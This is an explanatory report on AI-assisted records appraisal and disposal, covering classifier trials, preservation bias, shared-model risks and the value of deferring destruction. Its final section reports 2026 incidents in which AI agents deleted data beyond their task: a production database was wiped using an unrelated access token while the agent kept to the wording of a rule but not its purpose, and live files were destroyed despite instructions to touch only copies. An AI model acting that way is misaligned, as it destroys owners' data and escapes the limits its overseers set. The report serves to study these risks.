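| Method | Accuracy | Records to keep: found | Records to keep: missed | Files wrongly kept |
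|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing | 77% | 0 | 4,296 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes | 84% | about 1,290 | about 3,010 | about 30 |
| Logistic regression | 96% | about 3,870 | about 430 | about 290 |

Naive Bayes was 84% accurate but missed 70% of the records it should have kept. Logistic regression did much better and beat all five commercial products, but the comparison was uneven. The archive trained its tool on 96% of the data, whereas one supplier used only 6% because someone had to label the files by hand in its software. That product had the weakest combined score for recall and precision. A department with a disorganised drive would face much the same problem, since it would have no labels until its staff made some.

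The programs were also scored against labels that each file had inherited from its parent folder, so they were learning to guess from a file's text what kind of folder it came from. The label was wrong whenever a file's value differed from its folder's, as with a trivial email in an important folder or an important email in a disposable one. The 96% therefore measures agreement with the archive's filing and doesn't show that the tool recognised valuable records.

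The mix of files in the test probably also made the tool's results look better than they would be in practice. In the test, 23% of the files were worth keeping, but departments have traditionally selected only 2% to 5% of their paper records. Logistic regression found 90% of the files worth keeping and wrongly kept about 2% of the others. If those rates held for 100,000 files of which 5,000 were worth keeping, it would find 4,500 of them and wrongly keep 1,900 others, so precision would fall from 93% to 70%. If only 2,000 were worth keeping, precision would be 48%, and the archive would receive more unwanted files than wanted ones.

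Some classes were so rare that the programs had almost nothing to learn from. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues warn that a model might never recognise one of the four permanent classes and would then mark all the records in that class for disposal. Language models ease this problem because they can work from the written definition of a class, as Te Papa's did, without hundreds of examples. But testing them still requires labelled examples, which are hard to find for a rare class.

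Kuppili Venkata and colleagues had no figures for human performance either, so they could not say whether a recall of 90% was good. Records managers working through a large shared drive might miss more than 10% of the valuable files, or fewer.

### Newer results

The Cabinet Office tested its word-scoring tool on a random sample of labelled files and estimated an error rate of under 0.6%, compared with about 1% for human reviewers. It is unclear what these are percentages of. If 0.6% of the 1,663,180 files the Cabinet Office destroyed in July 2022 were valuable, it lost about 10,000 valuable files. If the rate refers to all 5.1 million files reviewed, the number could be as high as 30,600.

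Neither figure measures recall, the share of valuable files that the tool kept, which the department needs to judge how well the tool protects history. The Cabinet Office says that, for some file types, at most 1% of files are valuable. If the true share for one type were 0.5%, a program that deleted every file of that type would have an error rate of 0.5%, which meets the department's limit of less than 1%, but its recall would be zero.

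The tool is very good at applying its rules, because it always treats the same words in the same way, but the rules may not identify which records are valuable. For instance, it recommends deleting an email that contains no words from its list of valuable terms and at least one from its list of worthless ones, such as "admin" or "template". An email containing a supervisor's improper instruction could easily meet both conditions. The Cabinet Office also has to adjust the lists for each collection, since a term that marked important documents in 2005 may not do so in 2022.

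A language model can go beyond fixed lists. The closest recent measurement of how well it does so comes from litigation. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) compares a commercial generative AI tool with human reviewers who had coded the same documents. The tool identified documents relevant to a case with 89% recall and 85% precision, but its results were more mixed when it sorted documents by legal issue. That fits the experience at Te Papa, where choosing between neighbouring classes was the hard part. However, lawyers define relevance for one case and can explain it in the instructions, while a retention schedule may contain dozens of classes written years earlier for an entire organisation.

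Few other studies measure this kind of work. *Tracing the Past, Predicting the Future* (2025), a systematic review of AI in archives and records management, covers 45 papers from 2011 to 2023, 40% of which are also reviews. Its preprint, *AI in Archival Science* (2024), counts only five papers on appraisal, including a survey of the field and a project to find hate speech about COVID-19 in a social media archive. *ArcGPT* (2023) introduced a language model for archives and a benchmark that includes predicting retention periods. Such a benchmark can show whether a model reproduces the periods archivists assigned, but not whether those periods were sensible.

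The international project InterPARES Trust AI has studied retention mainly by examining products and asking practitioners. *Dr. Pat Franks Advances AI Research in Records and Information Management* (Kemp, 2023) describes how the team began by assessing 25 software products advertised as using AI. They compared the products with international records standards, asking whether each one could carry out retention and disposal, how well it did so, and whether users could customise or train it. The final report, *Employing AI for Retention & Disposition in Digital Information and Recordkeeping System* (Bunn, Franks and colleagues, 2024), combined a literature review with a survey and focus groups. These methods can show what records managers want from AI and where they distrust it, but not how often a product picks the right retention class.

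Jenny Bunn also worked on the appraisal recommendations by Bayeck and colleagues, which came from a separate webinar. The recommendations are for institutions to ask first whether a problem needs AI, adapt commercial products whose makers may know little about appraisal, start with a small set of records, and have archivists and developers agree in advance on how to measure success. Te Papa followed the first by trying word matching before AI. The last is harder to follow because someone must decide which mistakes matter most.

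### Keeping email by role

Institutions can avoid having people or software classify individual emails by keeping or destroying whole accounts. US federal agencies have had this option since 2013 under an approach called Capstone. An agency lists its most senior posts and permanently keeps the email of whoever holds them. It treats everyone else's email as temporary, usually keeping it for seven years, or three for some support staff.

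Like any rule based on rank, Capstone loses important emails from junior staff. These errors are predictable, so an archivist can review the list of posts and add any office whose records matter more than its rank suggests. A language model might keep some of the junior staff's emails, but its mistakes are scattered over thousands of messages and much harder to anticipate. Capstone also depends on an accurate list and on people using their own accounts. If a deputy or assistant handles a senior official's correspondence, the important messages may be in an account that the agency will delete.

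The UK trial offers some support for rules based on where a record sits. A decision tree, which sorts files by a series of simple questions, reached 93.4% accuracy using details such as file type, size and top-level folder, without reading the text. This is partly because the archive's labels came from folders, which gives a large advantage to a program that knows the folder. The team also ran the tree on a badly organised shared drive, where it picked out 32 documents for permanent preservation. Staff agreed with every choice, but 32 is a small number, and the paper doesn't report how many valuable documents the tree missed.

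*AI Insights* suggests combining the two approaches by having AI rank whole accounts, sites and folders. The ranking would be based on how central the work was to the organisation, how much it influenced later decisions, the legal and financial risks, and how much authority the people involved had. In the guidance's example, the top 10% to 20% go in a long-term retention band and the bottom 40% to 50% in a short-term one. This could identify an important junior team that a list of senior posts would miss. But with fixed percentages, how long an account is kept depends partly on which other accounts it is ranked against, so the same mailbox might be kept for longer in a department where fewer accounts are important. The guidance describes such ideas as largely experimental.

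An archive could test whether reading the messages is worthwhile by applying Capstone and a language model to the same mailboxes. Archivists who did not know either method's results would then read a random sample and mark the emails they would keep. The archive could compare how many valuable emails each method lost for the same amount of storage. None of the trials described here made that comparison.

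### What the trials left out

All the measured results compare the software's decisions with earlier human ones, such as a folder label or a reviewer's code. None tests whether researchers later needed what the software would have discarded. Finding that out could take decades, but an archive could get an early indication by having a model appraise a collection that opened long ago, without telling it which documents historians have cited. The archive could then count how many of the cited documents the model would have rejected. This would still miss the needs of people who don't publish, and the model might recognise famous documents from its training data.

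The UK products also judged documents one at a time, without considering the rest of the folder or series, and Te Papa's model received one catalogue entry at a time. An expense claim can be judged on its own, but a reply that says only "agreed, go ahead" may be worthless or may authorise a war, depending on the message it answers. An agent that can open the rest of the file might interpret such a record better than these scores suggest, or it might be misled by another document and misclassify the entire thread.

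None of the trials had an AI agent dispose of records. Te Papa's model returned the name of a class, the UK products attached labels, and a person ran the deletion command at the Cabinet Office. An agent with permission to delete would also have to notice when a folder had to be kept because of a lawsuit, confirm that the schedule was still in force, and stop when two rules conflicted.

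## Bias in what gets preserved

A single success rate for a whole collection can hide that software loses some people's records more often than others'. Such losses cause archival silences. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *archival silence* covers both missing and distorted documentation, whether intentional or not. An agent that selects records can create these gaps, but many exist before it starts work.

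### Where silences come from

The anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (2015), in *Silencing the past*, a book that first appeared in 1995, identifies four moments at which silences enter history:

- In the making of sources, somebody writes down one event and leaves another unrecorded.
- In the making of archives, people assemble some sources and leave out others.
- In the making of narratives, historians retrieve some facts and ignore the rest.
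- In the moment of retrospective significance, a society settles which narratives count as history.

All four could affect the disability claim that a supervisor told a caseworker to refuse. Nobody wrote down the claimant's side. The office might then delete the emails, a historian might work only from the refusal letters, and later readers might think the subject unimportant.

Trouillot separates the moments at which silences enter history because they need different remedies. He could tell the story of one forgotten figure of the Haitian Revolution, a former slave who became a colonel, by rearranging evidence already in the sources. For the revolution as a whole, there were no neglected facts to add. People at the time found it unthinkable, and the sources already treated it as insignificant.

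When a record seems to be missing, it helps an agent's designer to ask whether nobody made it, no archive kept it, or an archive kept it but readers can't find it. The word "silence" blurs these cases, and in *Archival Silences* Moss and Thomas question whether such a benign label suits the various kinds of destruction, concealment and absence.

An appraisal agent directly controls only which existing records survive. It can't recover a conversation that nobody wrote down, but it can report that a claimant's file contains nothing by the claimant, so that an archivist can arrange an interview. It affects whether readers find a surviving record mainly when it also writes the description or discards other documents that explain the record. Better selection also can't fix differences in readers' ability to find and use open records.

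Caswell (2014), in *Seeing Yourself in History*, uses the term symbolic annihilation to describe what these gaps do to the people missing from archives. Feminist media scholars in the 1970s used it for what happens to marginalised groups when the media omit, grossly under-represent, malign or trivialise them. Caswell and Samip Mallick founded the South Asian American Digital Archive in 2008 after finding that no US archive systematically collected South Asian American history, though about one in a hundred Americans has South Asian ancestry. In a keynote, Caswell (2023) attributes such gaps to predominantly white university and government archives.

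Symbolic annihilation includes maligning people, so an archive can commit it while keeping many records about them. If an agent keeps every police report about a neighbourhood but discards the residents' letters of complaint, the neighbourhood will still seem well represented in a count of surviving records. An archive therefore needs to check who wrote the surviving records as well as whom they describe.

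Caswell and Mallick's archive deals with all three kinds of missing record. Its First Days project asked immigrants to describe their first day in the United States, which produced more than eighty accounts that would not otherwise exist. The archive's largest collection came from the privately held family papers of a woman in Los Angeles whose grandfather was one of the first known Indian immigrants. The archive also digitised and linked small groups of records scattered across dozens of other archives. An appraisal agent at another archive could have assessed only these scattered records, so even a perfectly fair agent would have left most of the work undone.

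### How AI selection can favour some records

#### Learning from past selections

A program that learns from archivists' past decisions can exaggerate their preferences. Suppose two communities each produced 100 equally valuable files, and archivists kept 60 from one and 40 from the other. A program given only each file's community would agree with the archivists most often by keeping every file from the favoured community and none from the other. This would match 60% of their decisions, while keeping a random 60% of the favoured community's files and 40% of the other's would match only 52% on average. A real program would also use the text of the files, so it would rarely be this extreme, but training it to agree with past decisions pushes it in this direction whenever the text doesn't clearly predict what archivists would keep.

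Later evidence may not correct a mistaken decision to destroy records. An archive can measure how often readers use what it kept, but not how often they would have used what it destroyed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) discusses the same problem in hiring, using the multi-armed bandit model, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards and sees only the reward of the option chosen. A "greedy" chooser always takes the option with the best average so far. If the better option happens to do badly at first, the greedy chooser may abandon it and never find out that it was better. Similarly, if the first few collections of migrants' letters attract few readers, perhaps because their descriptions are poor, a greedy agent will stop keeping such letters, and the resulting lack of use will seem to confirm its decision.

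#### Minority languages, poor scans and missing metadata

Language models' training text over-represents certain languages and cultures, as *AI biases as asymmetries* notes, so a model may miss the importance of a record in a language that is rare in that text. The Cabinet Office's word lists have the same weakness. Unless they include Welsh words, the tool would recommend deleting a Welsh email about a hospital closure if its English footer contained the word "admin". Poor scans could cause similar errors, because text-recognition software may garble the names and words that would have marked a page as important.

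Missing metadata can also put some people at a disadvantage. *The Right to Be Remembered* (Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy, 2025) cites an analysis of 496,665 biomedical articles from 1966 to 2015. Between 46% and 57% of articles from countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom had a digital object identifier, the standard code for finding a publication online, compared with 0% to 2% of articles from Russia, Ukraine and Thailand. The paper discusses what chatbots leave out of their answers, but an appraisal agent that took complete metadata as a sign of importance would also overlook records with incomplete metadata.

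The size of these effects in appraisal is unknown. The success rates that Te Papa and the UK National Archives reported cover whole collections, so a much lower rate for one language or for faded pages would not show up in them.

#### Fluent and machine-written text

An agent may also favour records because of how they are written. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five language models pairs of texts about the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose which item to recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and also asked people to choose without knowing who had written what. The table gives the results for text by GPT-4.

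| Type of text | Models chose the GPT-4 version | People chose the GPT-4 version |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. The researchers therefore count only the excess over the human rate as bias. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) adds that the models seem to treat a style of prose as evidence that the product is better. The human comparison is weak, though, because it relied on 13 research assistants, six for each type of text. The models' preference was also no stronger than people's for film summaries by the older GPT-3.5, which models chose 56% of the time and people 57%.

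Human writers would probably still be at a disadvantage if an archive used one company's model to judge text that another company's model wrote. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the same data to see whether each model favoured its own writing beyond the general preference for machine-written text. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may be zero. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models screening résumés do favour their own writing, but there too, changing supplier would leave human writers at a disadvantage.

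None of these experiments involved appraisal, and the five models in the first date from 2023 and 2024. But the preference could affect choices that archives will increasingly face. Suppose a housing officer visits a damp flat and types hurried notes, and an AI tool turns them into a polished summary. An agent that removes overlapping records might keep the summary and discard the notes, which contain the tenant's own words. Żatuchin also cites research in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. If appraisal agents do the same, dialect, unusual spelling and badly scanned pages would count against a record.

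### Why the gap is hard to see later

Suppose two communities each have 1,000 records of lasting value, and an agent keeps 900 of the first community's and 700 of the second's. Its recall is 90% for the first and 70% for the second, but its overall recall of 80% doesn't show the difference. If the first community had 19,000 valuable records and the agent's recall for each community stayed the same, overall recall would be 89%, and the smaller community's losses would barely affect it.

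Once the office destroys the rest, nobody can measure the gap from the archive. A researcher who counts 900 and 700 records cannot tell whether the agent served the second community badly or whether that community left fewer records. An agent with 90% recall for both would have produced the same totals if the second community had started with 778 valuable records. A list of destroyed files would help a little by showing how many came from each community, but it would not show how many were worth keeping.

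Later reviews could widen the gap. If the archive reviewed its holdings twice more with new models that had the same recall rates but made independent errors, 729 records would remain from one community and 343 from the other. Running the same model again would remove fewer records, since it would mostly approve those it had approved before. But a model trained on the surviving records would have fewer examples from the second community.

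### One model in many archives

Archives that share a model lose the protection of deciding differently. Suppose ten archives each hold a copy of the same record, and each has a 0.2 probability of destroying its copy. If their errors are independent, the probability that every copy disappears is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model with the same instructions and always reach the same decision, the probability is one in five. Each archive destroys 20% of its copies in both cases, so none could detect the danger by checking its own error rate.

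Real archives would fall in between, but even a little shared judgment makes losing every copy of a record much more likely. If the ten archives reached a common decision on only one record in ten and decided independently on the rest, they would lose every copy about 2% of the time, roughly 200,000 times as often as with fully independent errors.

Archives could end up using the same model without planning to, because few can afford to build their own. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that eight of the ten largest US federal agencies use the same résumé-screening service. Each archive might also have a good reason to choose the same model, but Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a group can make worse decisions overall when everyone uses the same algorithm, even one that is more accurate than the alternative for any member alone.

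Buying models from different companies helps only partly, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

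*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) offers a partial explanation. When decision-makers shared training data, the same individuals reliably lost out under all of them. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Models from rival companies can share much of their training text.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, using language models chosen at random. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Part of the difference is harmless, because some applicants were a poor fit for the job and the models may all have been right to rank them low.

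Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate this danger. They argue that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up unemployed whether firms use one algorithm or many, because a firm that loses its first choice hires the next person on the list. This is a good argument about hiring, but it doesn't apply to archives, because ten archives can all keep the same record, while two firms can't employ the same person full-time. Suppose each archive has room for 100 of the same 1,000 records. With one shared ranking, they would all save the same 100. If they chose independently at random, they would save about 650 different records, though many would be less valuable. A shared agent could do better than either method if it knew what every archive held and divided the records between them, but it would have to be built to do this.

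### Whether human archivists are fairer

Defenders of AI selection can reply that human appraisal is also biased, and that bias is easier to test in a machine. The first claim is clearly true. Caswell and Mallick found that American archives had overlooked South Asian Americans even though they shared no software, so having many independent archivists had not protected that community. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people make correlated errors because they share a culture and often the same information. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Models may have learned some of their biases from people. Spiro found that the models' errors across five subjects closely resembled errors human forecasters had made before ChatGPT existed, although five subjects are too few to establish a pattern.

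An agent can be easier to test for bias than an archivist. A tester can give the agent the same 2,000 records again with the names changed or the spelling corrected and see whether its decisions change. An archivist would remember the records and might behave differently when watched. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination is easier to trace when one algorithm makes every decision than when many interact. But these advantages only matter if someone tests the agent before the office destroys anything, includes enough records from the people at risk, and has the authority to stop the destruction. The test also has to use the same model and instructions as the real run.

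A test that uses only surviving records can miss bias. In *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026) tested a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, using works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and phrases about quality and influence. They found no significant difference between works by men and women, but warn that their scores were too crude to detect subtle bias. They also had to exclude 618 of their 1,500 objects, or 41%, because they could not assign a gender to the maker. Guilds historically shut women out, and much of what women made at home entered catalogues anonymously or under a male relative's name, so the excluded objects may include much of the work that a test of gender bias most needs. An archive that tests its agent on an old collection has the same problem, because earlier archivists have already removed the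 records they undervalued.

### Testing and correcting selection before destruction

The most direct safeguard is to measure recall separately for each group before any records are destroyed. Suppose the two communities each have 10,000 records, 1,000 of them valuable, and the agent marks 8,000 from each for destruction, including 100 valuable records from one community and 300 from the other. Archivists could draw 400 rejected records at random from each and judge them without seeing the agent's reasons. On average they would find 5 valuable records in one sample and 15 in the other, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce. With samples of 100, they would expect to find about one and four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

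Finding 15 valuable records in a sample of 400 implies about 300 in the full 8,000. If the archivists also checked a sample of what the agent kept, they could estimate its recall for each community. At the Cabinet Office's estimated reading speed, one person could read all 800 rejected records in about a day, although judging their value carefully would take longer. If the gap were real, the archive could make the agent keep more doubtful records from the second community, though it would then store more worthless ones. Alternatively, people could review that community's records instead.

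Assigning records to groups can itself introduce errors. Singh and colleagues inferred artists' gender from first names and were right for 96 of the 100 they checked, but for only 18 of 20 from the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Inferring ethnicity from names would be even riskier, and a government might not want its archive to hold a list of the results. An archive can often group records by language, scan quality, office or type of author instead, which are easier to observe and closer to the likely causes of failure.

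Testers can check for a preference for fluent prose by giving the agent a rough and a polished version of a record with the same facts. Its decision should not change. If the agent compares records in pairs, testers should also swap the order of the records. In experiments with products, papers and films, order alone decided about 40% of the choices in a typical run, according to Żatuchin.

Permanently keeping a random sample of rejected records would show later archivists what the agent discarded and give future models examples that the old model would have removed. It would also make archives that share a model less alike. If each of the ten archives independently kept a random 5% of what the model rejected, the probability of losing every copy of a record would fall from 20% to 12%. An agent could instead give extra weight to kinds of record it has little data on. Hedden and Raghavan cite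 a study of one large company's hiring data in which this kind of method chose a more diverse set of candidates than greedy methods did.

Another option is to destroy a record only when several different models reject it. If three models each wrongly reject 20% of valuable records and their errors are independent, all three will reject only 0.8% of them. Correlated errors would push that figure back towards 20%, so an archive should measure how often the models fail together before relying on their agreement. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) examines how far training can reduce such joint failures, which is still an open question.

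All these tests depend on somebody's judgment of which records are valuable. If the archivists who judge the samples share the agent's blind spots, the measured recall will be high for everyone. Community appraisal addresses this by letting the people the records concern help decide what to keep. At the South Asian American Digital Archive, board members set priorities with advice from people at public events, then decide on each item as volunteers scan it. A government archive could not do this for millions of emails, but it could ask community members to judge the test samples and name the subjects that matter to them. They might also say that some records about them should not be kept.

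Community appraisal needs money and can be biased too. Caswell reported that the archive took in $37,485 the previous year and that its board was disproportionately academic, second-generation and of Indian descent, although the archive also covers people from countries such as Bangladesh and Nepal. Gabiola, Brilmyer and colleagues (2022) examine symbolic annihilation within community archives. An institution that consults only a community's best-known organisation could therefore miss the same people it misses.

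## Destroying records and guarding against mistakes

Institutions destroy most of the records they make, usually for good reason. Destruction is authorised when an approved schedule or a court order allows it, the records' retention period has ended, and no other duty requires the institution to keep them. For example, a benefits office may delete routine correspondence two years after a claim closes, as its schedule requires, but not while the claimant is suing over the office's refusal of the claim.

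Accidental loss happens when nobody meant to destroy the records, for example when a clerk empties the wrong folder. Unlawful destruction breaks a legal duty to keep them. In the UK, it is a crime for an official to destroy a record to keep it from someone who has requested it and is entitled to see it. That offence depends on intention, which is hard to apply to software. US federal regulations avoid this problem by treating accidental and unlawful destruction alike, so an AI agent's mistake counts whatever the agent was trying to do. An agency must report to NARA if it destroys a permanent or unscheduled record, a temporary record before its retention period ends, or a record that it had to keep for a lawsuit or a FOIA request.

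Records can also disappear through neglect. An office might let a cloud subscription lapse, or keep files in a format that no current program can open. An agent told never to delete records would still lose them this way unless someone also told it to check and copy them.

### The value of deciding later

An archive that keeps a worthless email can delete it later, but an archive that deletes a valuable one cannot get it back. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this asymmetry in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of developing a natural area, which people can postpone but not undo. If they expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an additional benefit, called option value, because they can still act on what they learn. This benefit exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking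 risks.

Suppose that keeping a record for 20 years costs 1, and that by then one record in 10,000 will prove to be worth 50,000 and the rest nothing. The expected value of a record is 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5, so keeping it brings an expected gain of 5 − 1 = 4. An agent that judged each record by its most likely outcome would destroy all 10,000, which would be the wrong decision even though 9,999 of them were worthless.

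Suppose the archive had to choose today between destroying the record and keeping it forever at a total cost of 6. Keeping it would lose 1 on average, so the archive should destroy it, for a gain of 0. If the archive can wait, it pays 1 to keep the record for the first 20 years and then pays the remaining 5 only if the record has proved valuable, which is rare. The expected gain is again almost exactly 4, so being able to decide later is worth about 4 per record.

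This depends on the archive later recognising the valuable record. If reviewers would miss it half the time, the expected gain falls to 1.5. It also depends on how likely a record is to become valuable. If only one expense claim in a million proved worth 50,000, each would have an expected value of 0.05, too little to justify paying 1 to keep it. Exact copies have almost no option value as long as the original is safe. The argument for waiting is strongest for records whose value is uncertain now but likely to become clearer, such as the emails of an office whose decisions people have begun to challenge.

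### Why "never delete" is not a neutral rule

If an institution forbids an agent to delete anything because it worries about the agent's mistakes, it moves the risk to the people the records describe. In the example above, destroying a record would be the better choice if the expected privacy harm were more than 4. A one in 1,000 chance of a leak that does 5,000 worth of harm is enough, because the expected harm is 5. A leak is also irreversible, so the archive risks a permanent loss whether it keeps the record or destroys it. Nobody knows the true figures, but an institution that forbids all deletion is assuming that the harm from keeping a record never outweighs the gain.

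In much of Europe, such a rule would also be illegal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU, prohibits organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. They may keep data longer if they process it solely for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, and protect it properly. An agent must therefore know why an office holds a record. If a benefits office no longer has the right to keep a claimant's file but an archive could lawfully preserve it, the agent should propose transferring the file instead of deleting it.

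Removing identifying details is sometimes better than either keeping or destroying the whole record. If the expected privacy harm is 6, keeping the record intact gives 5 − 1 − 6 = −2. If permanently removing names and addresses reduced the harm to 1 and the record's expected value to 4, keeping the anonymised version would give 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. But this still destroys part of the record, and an archive cannot restore it if someone later needs to know who the people were.

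### Records that people destroyed

Later events can change what a record is worth, as a British case shows. In 2010, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, destroyed landing cards that recorded the arrival of people from the Caribbean and other parts of the Commonwealth in the 1950s and 1960s. From 2012, the government increasingly required people to prove their immigration status to employers, landlords and public services. Commonwealth citizens who had settled in Britain before 1973 had a right to stay, but many had no papers to prove it. When the Guardian revealed the destruction in 2018, the Home Office said that keeping the cards could have breached data protection law and that they were not reliable evidence of continuous residence. Former staff said that colleagues had used the cards to confirm when people arrived.

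Both sides may be right, because a card that cannot prove residence can still support a claim when combined with school or tax records. Some of the information also survives in the National Archives, which holds passenger lists for ships that arrived from outside Europe and the Mediterranean up to 1960, but no comparable lists for later arrivals.

As British colonies approached independence, officials deliberately concealed records by burning some files, sinking others at sea and secretly shipping many to Britain. In 1961, the colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, directed that new governments should not receive papers that might embarrass the British government. Some officials had instructions to replace the files they removed with dummies so that no gap would show. In 2011, during a lawsuit by Kenyans over torture in colonial detention camps, the Foreign Office admitted that it held about 8,800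 files from 37 former colonies. Historians and lawyers could then use these files, but not the ones officials had destroyed.

In the United States, historians objected before any records were destroyed. In 2019, NARA approved a schedule that would let Immigration and Customs Enforcement destroy some of its records on detained immigrants. The American Historical Association and other groups sued. In March 2021, a federal judge ruled that NARA had acted arbitrarily because it had not properly considered the records' research value or answered significant public comments. The challenge was possible because NARA had to publish the proposed schedule and the records had to be kept for years before anyone could destroy them.

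### Deletions blamed on AI agents in 2026

The four best-known cases of 2026 show how an agent can destroy records while doing an unrelated task, and what determines whether anyone can recover them. None of the cases involved an agent carrying out a retention schedule.

#### The PocketOS database

In April, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When some login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted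 the database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane complains that Railway never warned the company of this and offered no way to limit a token. In Railway's own report on the case, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the token creation process did not make the option obvious. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody had intended to give the agent this power.

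The agent's instructions included a rule against running destructive Git commands unless a user asked for them. (Git keeps the history of a project's files.) The agent did its damage through a different system, so it could have followed that rule's wording while defeating its obvious purpose. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is plausible, but a model writes such an explanation afterward, and it may not reflect what actually produced the command.

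Recovery at first looked impossible. The ordinary backups were attached to the deleted volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could use was three months old. Its customers had to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the same delay now applied to both.

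#### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September, a developer reported losing 48,218 working files to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes eleven repair tasks on software for analysing stock options. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals unchanged. The first ten tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a test copy of the project.

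The technical details come from a Russian report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026). The existing script could not refresh the mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, and only 7,332 of them belonged to the mirror.

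The agent had access to both the copy and the originals, so only its instructions separated the two. The script also damaged the project's Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. Git could still list thousands of missing files by name but no longer had their contents. Neither report describes a successful recovery, and Antipov notes that nobody had independently confirmed the extent of the loss.

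#### A disputed television series

The October case may not have involved AI. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the claim in English. The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but its account is the only one from a named source. The raw footage survived, so editors could rebuild the series, though the premiere moved from November to 2027.

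Press coverage was slow to reflect the correction. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation in the subheading but tells the story of the rogue agent in the body.

#### A professor's lecture notes

On 4 November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus after asking Claude to renumber some pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes Claude admitting that it had deleted the files through its "own carelessness". The task required permission to change files, but Claude could evidently delete them too. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox's version history. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes the recovery to Claude's lack of access to that history.

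### How often agents destroy the wrong thing

These cases don't show how common such mistakes are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem. The figure could also be high or low depending on how many millions of tasks agents completed. Anyone counting cases from press reports would also have to decide whether to include the Swedish series.

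Benchmarks measure how often agents behave unsafely, but not in records work. *OpenAgentSafety*, released in 2025, gave agents real file systems, browsers and command lines, and tested for eight kinds of risk, including data loss. The five models tested behaved unsafely in 51% to 73% of the tasks where a safety problem could arise. Those figures combine data loss with other harms such as privacy breaches, and the test's designers chose tasks likely to lead agents into mistakes. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so current agents may do much better.

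A records office could run its own test on a copy of a shared drive. The testers could plant a folder that links to another drive, a file needed for a lawsuit, a retention schedule that is no longer in force and a powerful access token. They would then ask the agent to dispose of expired records and count how often it deleted something it should have kept. The copy should be on a separate machine because the agent could delete real files during the test, as in the Tom's Hardware headline *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

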